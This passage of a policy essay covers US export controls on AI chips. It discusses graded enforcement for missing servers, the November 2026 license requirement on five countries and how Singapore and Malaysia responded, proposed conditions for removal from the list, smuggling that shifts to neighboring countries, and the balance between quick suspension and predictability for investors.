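An honest country will rarely reach the threshold of four gaps. A country missing 1 percent of its servers has about a 3 percent chance of reaching it in at least one of a year's four quarters, while a country missing 5 percent has about a 95 percent chance.

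The response should then match what the review finds.

| Finding | Response | Time to cure | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports, or a refused visit | Written notice and extra checks | 60 days | All deliveries |
| Failure on one test | Exporter holds the next portion | 180 days | Replacements and orders already licensed |
| Failure after the cure period | Limit returns to its old level | New application after 12 months | Replacements, once the stock is below the old limit |
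| Government seizes chips or helps a barred user | Exporter stops chips, parts and support | None | Security patches only |

Security patches should continue even in the worst case, because an unpatched data center is easier for third parties to rob.

The exporter should hold the next portion of chips as soon as a review finds a failure, and discuss the remedy afterward. If deliveries continued at 5,000 chips a month during a 180-day cure period, 30,000 more could arrive while the two governments negotiated.

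Companies in good standing need protection from their government's failures. A shipment that has left the supplier under a valid license should be allowed to arrive. A data center that has passed its audits and accounted for all its servers for two years should keep receiving replacements even after the country returns to its old limit. This protection has to end if the government is seizing chips, because it could take these companies' servers too.

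### The November 2026 requirement for five countries

On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring a license for AI chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, following almost none of this procedure. Exports to these countries had generally needed no license since BIS abandoned the January 2025 tiers.

BIS cited a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion in its summary of the rule but later called the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, since a risk can be higher than normal and still be acceptable. A ministry trying to get its country off the list would need to know which standard applied.

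American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, presumably because BIS expects their parent companies to be easier to supervise. That is reasonable, but it bases the exemption on nationality instead of a compliance record. Exempting any company that has passed its checks for two years would cover most of the same firms and give the others an incentive to comply.

The rule took effect four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it. BIS included a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments already in transit, according to Morrison Foerster, and is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, while the rule is in force. BIS said in its press release that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so it may be the wrong agency for a foreign official to ask about getting off the list.

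It is too early to learn much from licensing results. At the 2025 average processing time of 62 days, a company that applied on the day the rule took effect would get an answer around 20 January 2027.

Singapore's government responded by offering cooperation. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, set out that aim on 17 November. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised firm action against companies that use Singapore to get around export controls. According to CNA, Wong also said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are transshipped and that any impact would be manageable. That should reassure Singaporean investors more than it does Washington, because transshipped goods are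 the ones an exporter worried about diversion wants to trace.

Malaysia has more to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the US rules, but Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was waiting for Washington to officially communicate the requirements before informing the country's approved projects. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also reports a call for guidance for companies facing the new licensing rules.

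By 6 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was calling the situation "quite worrying", though under control for now. According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), he asked two ministers to find out from chipmakers how the restrictions would affect them, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He was also discussing a joint approach with Wong and seeking a common position among members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc.

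Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data-center boom. That seems too strong as long as American-owned companies can still buy without a license, although operators that depend on Chinese tenants may well close. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expected damage to reputations and ambitions, but the article also presented the curbs as a chance to toughen oversight. Governments are more likely to do so if they know what they would gain from it.

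### A condition for getting off the list

In its summary of the rule, BIS says the Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but it gives no condition there for removing one. By contrast, the FAA gives each country it downgrades a list of findings to correct, even though it acts on its own authority.

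A removal condition should address the reason for the listing. BIS listed the five for diversion, so the condition should use the tests of enforcement and missing chips. It can leave out data-center security, and also cloud customers, which the same rule covers worldwide through a separate control. A workable draft would be:

1. Within 30 days of a country's request, BIS gives its government the names of chip importers and the quantities shipped. The country builds a complete import registry from them.
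2. The country requires a permit to re-export any AI chip above a stated performance, whatever its origin.
3. Its police or customs officers open an inquiry into at least nine of every ten credible leads from BIS within 60 days, and report how each one ends.
4. After 12 months, if 300 random checks have found no more than three unexplained gaps, BIS presumes approval of license applications and decides them within 30 days.
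5. After 24 months, if 600 checks have found no more than ten gaps, BIS removes the country from the list. A country with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents has to meet the stricter percentage for its stock.
6. The listing ends after three years unless BIS publishes new evidence for keeping it.

Singapore could probably begin quickly, since it has already offered to help with checks. Malaysia can't begin until it has the importer list it requested, so BIS has to act first. The talks on trusted access between Singapore and the United States, reported by CNA, would be a good place to settle these terms. Any government or company can also propose them to BIS before the comment period closes.

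### When smuggling moves next door

Controls on some countries may push smugglers into others. After Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, shipments of cars and electronics to several of its neighbors rose steeply, and many of those goods went on to Russia. Similarly, Chinese companies reportedly bought AI chips through subsidiaries in countries that the first American controls didn't cover.

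Suppose smugglers take 10,000 chips a year through a listed country and 1,000 through its unlisted neighbor. A new license requirement cuts the listed country's figure to 4,000, but 5,000 of the displaced chips go through the neighbor instead. Smuggling through the listed country has fallen by 60 percent and smuggling through the neighbor has risen to six times its earlier level, but the total has fallen only from 11,000 to 10,000. An exporter that judged each country by its own figure would credit the listed country's government with a reform and blame the neighbor's for negligence, although neither government had changed anything.

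Removal from the list has to depend partly on what a country's own officials did, such as pursuing leads. If its losses fell only because the license requirement drove smugglers to a neighboring country, the smugglers may come back when BIS lifts the requirement. The neighbor should get a warning and help before it is demoted. Meanwhile, the exporter can hold unusually large orders for the neighbor until someone has visited the buyer.

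Electricity use gives an early sign of trouble. At about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by Humain's Saudi program, 10,000 new chips need 31 megawatts. If a country imports that many chips but its data centers draw only 5 more megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else.

Blocking smuggling in one country rarely pushes all of it elsewhere. Smugglers need freight agents, willing sellers and a plausible buyer, and a few thousand extra servers are conspicuous in a country that normally imports a few hundred. They are more likely to move to countries with a large lawful trade. Within the five listed countries, they may try to buy from companies that don't need licenses because their parents are American. BIS should check the reports on those sales first.

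An exporter should still penalize countries individually, because a government can't control its neighbor's ports. But the exporter should measure losses across the whole region and publish that total as the test of its policy. The common ASEAN position that Anwar wants could help if it included shared import and export records, so that a server leaving Singapore for Johor appeared in both countries' data. An exporter could give credit for shared records in the enforcement test. If the members only agree to lobby Washington together, the exporter will learn nothing new about where its chips are.

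### Fast suspension and predictable rules

An exporter wants to stop deliveries the day it learns of a breach, but investors want to know, before they pay for a building and a power line, that chips will arrive in two years' time. American practice has given investors little to plan with, and not only on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) added two months to the suspension of a separate rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. BIS had published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November. The extension was published on the day the suspension was due to end.

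A data-center company in Malaysia with Chinese-linked customers now has to watch three dates: 10 January 2027, when the extended suspension ends; 19 January, when comments on the chip rule close; and 17 February, the deadline for licenses to keep serving barred customers. A bank considering a loan can't easily estimate what the company will be allowed to buy in March.

There is still a good case for acting quickly. If the exporter wrongly holds a portion of 12,500 chips for 90 days, the owners lose at most $54 million in rent, at $2 per chip per hour. If it wrongly delivers the portion, a government that has broken its commitments has 12,500 more chips for about five years. The exporter can correct a wrongful hold by delivering late, but it has no similar remedy for a wrongful delivery.

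That argument supports a short, narrow hold, but not cutting off a whole country without notice. The exporter should be able to hold undelivered chips immediately if it cites, in writing, grounds from the published list of triggers. The hold should lapse after 90 days unless the assessment team has found a breach. If it lapses, the exporter should deliver the chips ahead of newer orders. Returning a country to its pre-promotion limit should take longer and require a full review. A lender could put a price on a 90-day delay with stated causes, much as it already does for a late grid connection.
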